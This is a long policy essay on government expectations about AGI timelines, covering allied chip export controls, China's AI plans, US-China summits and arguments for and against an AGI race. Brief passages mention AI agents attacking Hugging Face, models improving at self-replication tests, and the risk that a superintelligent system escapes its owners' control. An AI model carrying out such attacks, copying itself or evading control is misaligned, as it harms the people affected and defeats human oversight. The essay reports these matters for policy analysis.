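Setting up a committee requires much less confidence that AGI will arrive soon than building a national AGI project does. Suppose a committee's contingency plan costs $50 million and would save $10 billion if AGI arrived within three years. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of that is above 0.5%. A crash programme that costs $50 billion and would save $100 billion in that case is worth it only if the chance is above 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why an official can reasonably order the plan while thinking that AGI within three years is unlikely.

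Some preparations take much longer than others. The Pentagon can write a plan in months, and the NSA had 120 days to develop its cyber tests, but a secure data centre may need a power supply that takes five years to build. A government that waits for good evidence of AGI before starting may finish too late. Officials deciding whether to start now have to judge how likely early AGI must be to justify the expense, and none of these strategy documents gives a figure.

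## What do allied governments assume about the pace of AI?

The Netherlands and Japan make machines that Chinese chip factories need, so the US controls work much better when both countries cooperate. Both governments have justified their restrictions by citing the military uses of advanced chips, without relying on a forecast about AI. The British government has done much more work on how fast AI may improve, but it prepares for a wide range of outcomes.

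### What the Netherlands restricted and why

In December 2022, two months after the first broad US controls, Dutch ministers said their own controls on chip technology should keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons of mass destruction, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The Dutch government (2023) repeated these aims in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, when it announced limits on the most advanced DUV lithography machines and on some machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers. The technological advances that ministers predicted were in chipmaking.

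The rule took effect that September. In her explanation in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote that advanced chips could be crucial to some military applications and could help in developing weapons of mass destruction. She added that uncontrolled exports might have other significant long-term effects on security, but she didn't name those effects or mention AI or AGI.

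As with the American rules, the law limits what this omission can prove, because an EU country can require export licences for items missing from the common EU list only for reasons of public security or human rights. But BIS worked under a similar constraint and still wrote at length about AI models in 2023. The Dutch omission is therefore fairly good evidence that AI was not a central reason for the rule, although Schreinemacher may also have wanted to say as little as possible about a measure that mainly affected China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) described the rule as "country-neutral".

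The technical limits were aimed at advanced chips in general. One of the two conditions for requiring a licence was that a DUV machine could draw features of 45 nanometres or less. The rule calculates this size as a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use. With light of 193 nanometres, an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 can draw features of about 36 nanometres, so it meets this condition. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 can only draw features of about 52 nanometres, so it is not covered.

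The second condition was that the machine could align a new pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.5 nanometres. The method SMIC used to make 7-nanometre chips depends heavily on alignment because several exposures have to fit together. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the rule to machines that align patterns to within 2.4 nanometres (Staatscourant, 2024). ASML said at the time that this moved licensing of two of its older models from the American government to the Dutch one.

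The Dutch government published another extension of its export controls on 15 January 2025, the same day as the AI Diffusion Rule. The extension added inspection machines, more deposition equipment, some software, and even equipment that raises the output of a restricted lithography machine by 1%. The government again cited military uses (Staatscourant, 2025). That May, the Dutch government (2025) told parliament that chips were crucial to a long list of sectors, with AI listed between communications and food production. In its opening paragraph, it forecast that the chip market would pass $1 trillion in 2030.

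### Japan's test of military use

In March 2023, Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, covering more stages of production than the first Dutch rule. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 types of deposition equipment and four for lithography, with the rest for cleaning, etching, heat treatment and inspection.

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measure was not an export ban. He said officials would check for a risk of military use and allow the export if there was none. He also denied that Japan was following the United States, according to the trade ministry (METI) transcript *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura* (2023).

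The ministry has kept to this reasoning. In 2024 it added quantum computers and the technology for a newer type of transistor to its export controls (Baker McKenzie, *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items*). METI (2025) said the next round, in force since 28 May 2025, was meant to prevent the military use of important and emerging technologies. Thomson Reuters' *Japan expands export controls on advanced technology* (2025) reported that the government was particularly worried about precision-guided weapons and about quantum computers that could break encryption. A government could have both worries without expecting AI to improve.

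But military risk doesn't explain why both countries acted when they did. The United States had asked them to adopt restrictions like its own, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*, and by February 2023 journalists were asking Nishimura about a reported agreement among the three governments. His denial is hard to take at face value. Most likely, American pressure determined the timing, and each government found reasons that suited its own law and politics. If so, a scaling forecast did influence the Dutch and Japanese controls, but the forecast was American, and the two allies didn't need to share it to help carry out the policy.

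### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress on chipmaking machines, would test how far allies will go without sharing that belief. It would give them 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also affect Japanese companies. Hamamoto, who runs a Japanese consultancy, notes that the House version allows 240 days and that several Japanese toolmakers earn over 30% of their revenue in China.

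The Dutch have objected mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". By June 2026 Dutch ministers had gone to Washington about the bill twice in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

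ASML has a lot of money at stake, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from nearly a third the year before. But the company and Dutch politicians also argue that the bill would be counterproductive. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. In early December, Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

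Dassen's argument rests partly on long-run effects. China would lose machines now and might gain a toolmaking industry years later, which is a poor trade for the United States if the competition lasts for decades. Someone who expects AI to decide the competition by 2028 would care much less about Chinese lithography in 2035. Dassen didn't frame the disagreement this way, and ASML would have a reason to oppose the bill on any timeline.

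### Britain's range of outcomes

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, its Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which uses five scenarios for 2030 to try to describe what different rates of progress would mean. In the slowest, AI disappoints. The best systems have only just moved beyond the generative AI of 2023, and companies use narrow tools for specific problems. In the fastest, one system may be so generally capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses. In another, freely available models act with startling autonomy in the late 2020s.

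The scenarios therefore allow for something like AGI by 2030, but also for nothing close to it. The office gave no probabilities because it wanted officials to test policies against each scenario. Without probabilities, the scenarios are hard to prove wrong and of limited use for deciding how much to spend. An official who thinks the fastest case has a 2% chance and one who thinks it has a 40% chance could both use them and still disagree about almost every budget.

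Britain's defence and security reviews of June 2025 give more definite dates, but the dates are for Britain's own plans. The *Strategic Defence Review* called for a "digital targeting web", a network connecting sensors to weapons, in 2027, and made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces. The *National Security Strategy* committed the country to spending 5% of its economic output on security by 2035. A targeting network needs AI that can sort through sensor data, which existing systems can do to some extent, so neither plan depends on AGI.

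The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Models succeeded at half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

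To forecast from trends like these, one must assume how long they will last, and small differences in the estimated rate matter a lot. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026 for its largely software tasks, it grows about a hundredfold. The two estimates cover different tasks and were made almost a year apart, so they don't contradict each other, but a government that planned around the slower one could be badly surprised.

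### A shared assessment without a shared forecast

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, but they didn't choose between these possibilities. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

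The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. A government can accept this whatever date it expects for AGI, which probably helps to explain why so many supported the work. Bengio told *Time* that the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

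One of the experts' extrapolations already looks cautious. They thought that if trends continued, AI could by 2030 do software tasks that take people several days. On METR's measure, public models had passed three working days by November 2026. The models can't yet do such work reliably, but progress has so far been closer to the experts' faster scenarios than to their slow one.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the clearest date of any allied leader. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. When asked for evidence, the Commission cited public statements by the heads of American AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. A group of scientists then asked her to withdraw the claim. Like the Biden White House's forecast, the Commission's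 came largely from the industry, so it shouldn't count as independent support for short timelines.

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* the month before, the Commission had expected the next generation of leading models to bring a leap towards AGI, but had given no year. It used this expectation to argue for very large European data centres, not for keeping chips from China.

### Pax Silica and the Paris Call

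Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025, asks allies to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Jacob Helberg, who had claimed in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, led the effort as a senior State Department official. The signatories endorsed much weaker claims than his, agreeing that AI would transform their long-term prosperity and that they needed reliable suppliers. China's restrictions on rare earths earlier in 2025 had given them good reason to want reliable suppliers even if AI progress stopped.

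The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing. According to a DutchNews article that Quell links to, it joined a US chip pact in June 2026 while still fighting the limits on ASML. This was probably the same pact. The Dutch government seems to want closer ties with the United States on chips as long as it keeps the final decision on Dutch exports.

Allies also saw a risk of depending on the United States that month, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, including for friendly countries such as Canada. The usual argument for export controls is that they will keep the United States and its allies ahead of China together. For an ally, that argument is weaker if Washington can withdraw the best models overnight, and weaker still if those models are about to become much more powerful. An ally that fully accepted short timelines might therefore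 put more effort into securing its own access to AI than into limiting China's.

Some allies have also sought agreements on safety without the United States. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. These promises would be useful for models that already exist, so governments could sign without agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

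## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build it before the United States does. American writing on the subject often assumes there is a race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, expects the race to intensify but lets each contributor define "race".

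A government can want to lead the world in AI without racing to AGI. To race, it would have to believe that AGI can be built fairly soon and that being first matters, and spend accordingly.

### What the state's plans aim at

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), set a target for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It listed uses from crop breeding to elder care and put the country's economic planning agency in charge of coordination, but did not mention AGI.

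Parts of the plan would help an AGI project anyway. The council wanted research on new model architectures, better Chinese AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The South China Morning Post took this emphasis on basic capabilities as a sign of ambitions beyond immediate applications. But the council also wanted cheap computing for everyone and more open-source models. Anyone, including the American military, can download an open model, so a government that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best models secret. Still, open release helps a country that is behind to win users, and China could stop releasing its models openly later.

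China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the word "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to AGI. The plan also mentions AI agents, which had become popular only a few months earlier, so the planners could probably have added more about AGI if they had wanted to.

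Even this phrase may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe models that already exist. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, also used it in April 2023, when it called for attention to the technology's development and its risks. How often the term appears is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese leaders expect.

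Most of what the planners wrote about AI concerns its use. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that many formulations repeat "AI Plus" almost word for word. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models were doing. The planners used their strongest language, a promise of "extraordinary measures", for self-reliance in key technologies. China could want self-reliance because of American export controls, regardless of its views on AGI.

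At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping also called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. That July he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was complaining about duplicated investment, so the question doesn't necessarily show that he is in no hurry. A leader who wanted to concentrate the country's chips in one place might have made the same complaint.

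### What the companies say and spend

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the clearest believer in AGI among Chinese AI executives. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that AGI was his company's goal and might take two, five or ten years. He said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He gave the interview before the company became famous, when he had less reason to tailor his answers to a foreign audience.

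Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI. In September he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, has also described AGI as its purpose since its early years.

Chinese AI companies spend heavily, but less than their American rivals. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one year. Zhipu spent around 2.2 billion yuan, roughly $300 million, on research in 2024, about seven times its revenue. DeepSeek doesn't publish its total costs, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that private guesses put the cost of its early-2025 model at around $500 million, far more than the company had claimed.

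These figures don't show how much the companies want AGI, because they might spend more if they could buy more chips. Their statements also need some caution, since Alibaba rents out computing power and customers who believe AGI is coming will probably rent more. The same is true of American companies. However, Zhipu's willingness to spend several times its revenue on research is harder to dismiss as marketing.

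### Why would a country in a race turn down chips?

The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell them. In July 2025, shortly after the United States agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The next month, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

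The H200 is a better test because it is much more powerful than either of those. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let it in, and two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved some purchases by large companies. McGuire said later in 2026 that he didn't think any H200s had reached China yet, though American delays may be part of the reason.

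Turning down chips is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is a few years off and that compute will decide who builds it. A government that believes this should take every good chip it can get, because its own industry may not have time to catch up. Turning down chips makes more sense for a government that expects the contest to last decades, because it gives up some computing power now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers and can improve.

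Beijing may have had other reasons to be cautious about buying American chips. It may have worried that the United States would cut off supplies again, or would use the chips to track or disable Chinese systems. The second worry had some basis, since American legislators had proposed requiring chips to report their location. The Financial Times also reported that Howard Lutnick's remarks about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology had insulted Chinese leaders. And officials may have thought that leading laboratories could rent or smuggle enough chips. Each of these could explain some caution, but a government convinced that AGI was two or three years away would probably have accepted the risks.

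### The arguments on each side

McGuire makes one of the stronger arguments that China would race if it could. He says that without export controls, Chinese companies "would scale massively" with state subsidies and build some of the world's largest AI data centres, much as China has expanded its power supply. He thinks China's modest spending shows that the controls work. He helped to design those controls, and his prediction doesn't explain why Beijing hesitated when better chips became available. But Beijing could refuse Nvidia's chips and still subsidise enormous data centres that use Chinese ones.

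Barath Harithas, formerly of CSIS, expects China to pool its chips so that at least one laboratory can stay close to the American ones. He points to a national computing network, launched in 2022, that aimed for 300 exaflops by 2025. By his estimate, five American AI companies already had about 30 times that much computing power at the end of 2024. He suggests that China may have chosen a modest target to avoid alarming the United States, and that it could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters, where nobody would notice the power use. This is possible, but he bases it on what a clever Chinese planner would do, not on anything Chinese officials have said. No target could count as evidence against his view if he would also read an ambitious one as a sign of racing.

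William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, who have studied Chinese research directly, argue that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. This fits the State Council's call to explore multiple technical paths. So even if China had few huge language-model training runs, that wouldn't prove it lacks interest in AGI. However, researching many routes at once would be an odd strategy if the race to AGI were going to end in two years.

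The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, and that Americans were treating a story as fact. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, expects planners to "bet big" on robots and other AI systems, with self-reliance and widespread use as the main themes. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier AI.

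The public evidence best fits a view between these two, in which some Chinese companies are racing to AGI while the state mainly wants AI used throughout the economy and welcomes the companies' work. The state benefits from their models whether or not they reach AGI, so it can support them without sharing their forecasts. American policy looks similar in some ways, since no main US strategy document gives a date for AGI either. The difference is that American companies have far more chips.

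Whether the Chinese state is racing, or only Chinese companies, matters for the argument that the United States must hurry because China is hurrying. If only the companies are racing, shortages of chips and money limit how fast they can go. The state could change that by giving one company everyone else's chips, as it does in *AI 2027*. As of August 2026, however, that scenario's forecasters had seen no sign of such a push.

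### Does American talk of a race change Chinese aims?

Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly feared that talk of a race could start one. Chinese officials who read about an American Manhattan Project for AGI might decide that they needed their own, even if they had doubted that AGI was close. In the collection edited at RAND, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter for stability even if those beliefs are wrong.

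So far the effect on China's stated aims looks small. Nine months after the USCC called for an American AGI project, the State Council published a plan that didn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan added only the one ambiguous phrase. Chinese leaders seem to guard AI more closely than before, though. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But DeepSeek had just shown how valuable such people were, which is enough to explain the instruction.

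Export controls have probably influenced China more than rhetoric has. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but the controls made that aim more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

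Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed combining slower AI development with chip controls, and Beijing's response shows how American proposals can look from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

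The ministry attacked America's motives but did not dispute Amodei's forecast. Officials could have given the same answer whether they expected AGI in 2027 or never, so it is weak evidence of when they think AGI will arrive. It does suggest that Chinese officials will be hard to persuade to slow down if the same plan calls for keeping China behind.

### The summits and the incident hotline

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from that summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

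The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said Xi seemed to like the new term. The two governments' statements are nearly identical apart from the name, so the American name isn't evidence that China had agreed to discuss machines smarter than people.

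Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to slow AI development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on the day of the September talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi spoke more warmly about cooperation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep AI under control. He might have said this whether he had a secret AGI project or simply wanted fewer export controls.

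By November the talks had a clearer purpose. Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warnings about serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It isn't clear who in Washington would have to call whom, or how soon, if OpenAI's agents attacked a Chinese company as they had attacked Hugging Face.

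Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced new limits on remote access to chips. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI. The disputes over chips remained unresolved, and the two were due to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

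The creation of the hotline shows that both governments take AI accidents seriously, as Xi had already been saying, but not how soon either of them expects AGI. A hotline is useful to two countries whether or not they are racing, as the one between Washington and Moscow was during the Cold War.

### How sure can an outsider be?

Outsiders can be fairly confident about what the Chinese government has asked its ministries and provinces to do, because it publishes those instructions and officials have to follow them. The instructions are overwhelmingly about using AI. It is much harder to know what Xi and the few people around him privately expect, because they publish no memoirs and no Chinese counterpart of Ben Buchanan has given long interviews about what the leadership believed.

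A secret project is even harder to rule out. Harithas thinks the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years after it happened. If he is right, the lack of evidence in December 2026 mostly shows that China had no such advance by about the end of 2024 or 2025. Beliefs in Beijing could also have changed since the five-year plan, particularly after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, and Trivium describes the speed of Chinese policy responses as "sometimes startling".

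Some signs that China had started trying to reach AGI first would be easy to see. Chinese laboratories might stop releasing their best models openly, or the government might merge the laboratories or start buying every Nvidia chip it was allowed to. A large hidden data centre would be a stronger sign, but foreign intelligence agencies would probably find it first and might not tell the public.

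## Does a race follow from the belief that AGI is near?

The belief that AGI is near doesn't by itself give a country a reason to race for it. The argument for racing needs four other premises, and people who agree about when AGI will arrive often disagree about them. Some people who expect very powerful AI within a year or two now want to slow its development.

In full, the argument for an American race is:

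1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage.
3. A rival, in practice China, is trying to build it first.
4. Racing makes the United States more likely to be first.
5. The winner will be able to control what it builds.

An early date for AGI makes the matter more urgent, but it can also make the other premises behind the case for racing less plausible. If AGI is two years away, China has little time to overcome its shortage of chips, so the United States may well be first without racing. Researchers also have less time to learn how to control such a system.

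The premise about China is doubtful, since the public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing while the state mainly wants AI in wide use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But China could start, and an American race might persuade it to.

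### Would the first country gain a decisive advantage?

People who make this claim often leave the advantage vague. Paul Triolo complained in The Cairo Review that officials feared China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching AGI first. Dario Amodei gave ChinaTalk a more concrete scenario in which a country suddenly acquires ten million people, all at the level of Nobel Prize winners in every field.

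The strongest argument for a decisive advantage is Dan Hendrycks's runaway scenario, in which many copies of an AI do AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Without the speed-up, rivals could probably tolerate a lead of that size.

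Even a large lead in AI might not let a country defeat a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe cyberweapons that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave it able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. To gain what they call a "strategic monopoly", the leading country would also have to take away that ability, perhaps by using AI to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher or to build a missile defence that works.

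AGI might not be enough to give a country a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which takes time and which rivals can also do. The paper argues that a decisive advantage would require superintelligence and a jump in ability too sudden for others to match. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 but slower progress afterwards can therefore still reject the claim about decisive advantage.

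Rendall and colleagues collect several other reasons for doubt. New ideas have to go through procurement and production, so even if an AI designed a perfect missile defence in a week, factories would still have to build it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Other writers expect spies to erase any lead before anyone can use it.

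Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, questions whether the race has a finish line. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into four areas: the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He argues that a lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" outcome, in which American companies lead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies lead in cheaper technology and its use in machines. He thinks Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely.

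Kahl's account fits the competition as of January 2026, but it doesn't answer the argument from self-improving AI. If automated research speeds up every other field, a lead in AI could soon become a lead in all of them. Bauschard (2026) partly answers this in *The Race to What?* by pointing out that military drones need minerals, factories and trained units however good the software is. He therefore thinks the important question is what one country could actually do to the other. Nobody knows how quickly very capable AI could expand factories, so a decisive advantage is possible but far from certain.

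### Would racing help?

Rushing improves a country's chance of reaching AGI first only if its rival doesn't rush as well. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of beating China if neither rushes, 90% if only the United States does, and 80% if both do. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how China could cancel the whole benefit by rushing too, leaving both countries with less-tested systems.

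Spying makes the benefit smaller still. If Chinese spies can steal the results of an American project, Katzke and Futerman argue, China can keep pace. If they can't, China may attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid the danger of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its power use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

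People at AI laboratories can feel that they have no choice but to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had to "join the cruel arms race". Liu was writing about his job, but a government that reasons this way assumes its rival will move at the same speed whatever it does. That assumption is reasonable for one engineer among thousands, but less so for a superpower, because its main rival watches its behaviour closely.

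### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

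- **War.** A rival would see a nearly finished project as a threat to its survival. It might gamble on a limited attack on data centres or chip factories.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. The United States could win the race and lose its democracy.

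The argument about control makes a stronger case that a failure would be severe than that it is likely. Rapid progress makes control harder, but that doesn't show that control would fail, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability of failure.

A government might also accept a serious risk if holding back looked worse. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. But if an agreement could cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be safer.

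Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each wants to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same. The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the United States should race whatever China does, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, so the table can't show which of these situations real governments think they are in.

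Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary such values in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume, partly from surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause allows maximum safety. When the two countries are nearly level, both tend to race unless they think losing control would be far worse than losing the race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

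Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause makes sense in more cases when governments are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. A confident forecast could therefore push countries towards a race even if it turned out to be wrong.

### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would last, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They think rivals can instead restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an idea they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks's co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

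If the United States were close to superintelligence, China would have a reason to disable the project first. China would be in danger if the United States lost control of the system, and at the mercy of the United States if it kept control. American leaders would know this, so they wouldn't try for dominance, and Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason.

A rival could begin by spying on researchers' phones and messages. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are too hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could still sabotage it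 during construction. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason. Satellites would easily spot a huge compound in the desert, and China would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed.

Deterrence of this kind works only if each country can tell what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A spy agency might find a data centre without learning whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. If AI research sped up tenfold, an agency that was two months behind would have missed twenty months of progress at the old pace.

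Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine code on site and report only whether a facility was building a dangerous new model, which would protect its other secrets. They admit this is speculative. Until such inspectors work, governments would rely heavily on spies, and a spy with enough access to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it.

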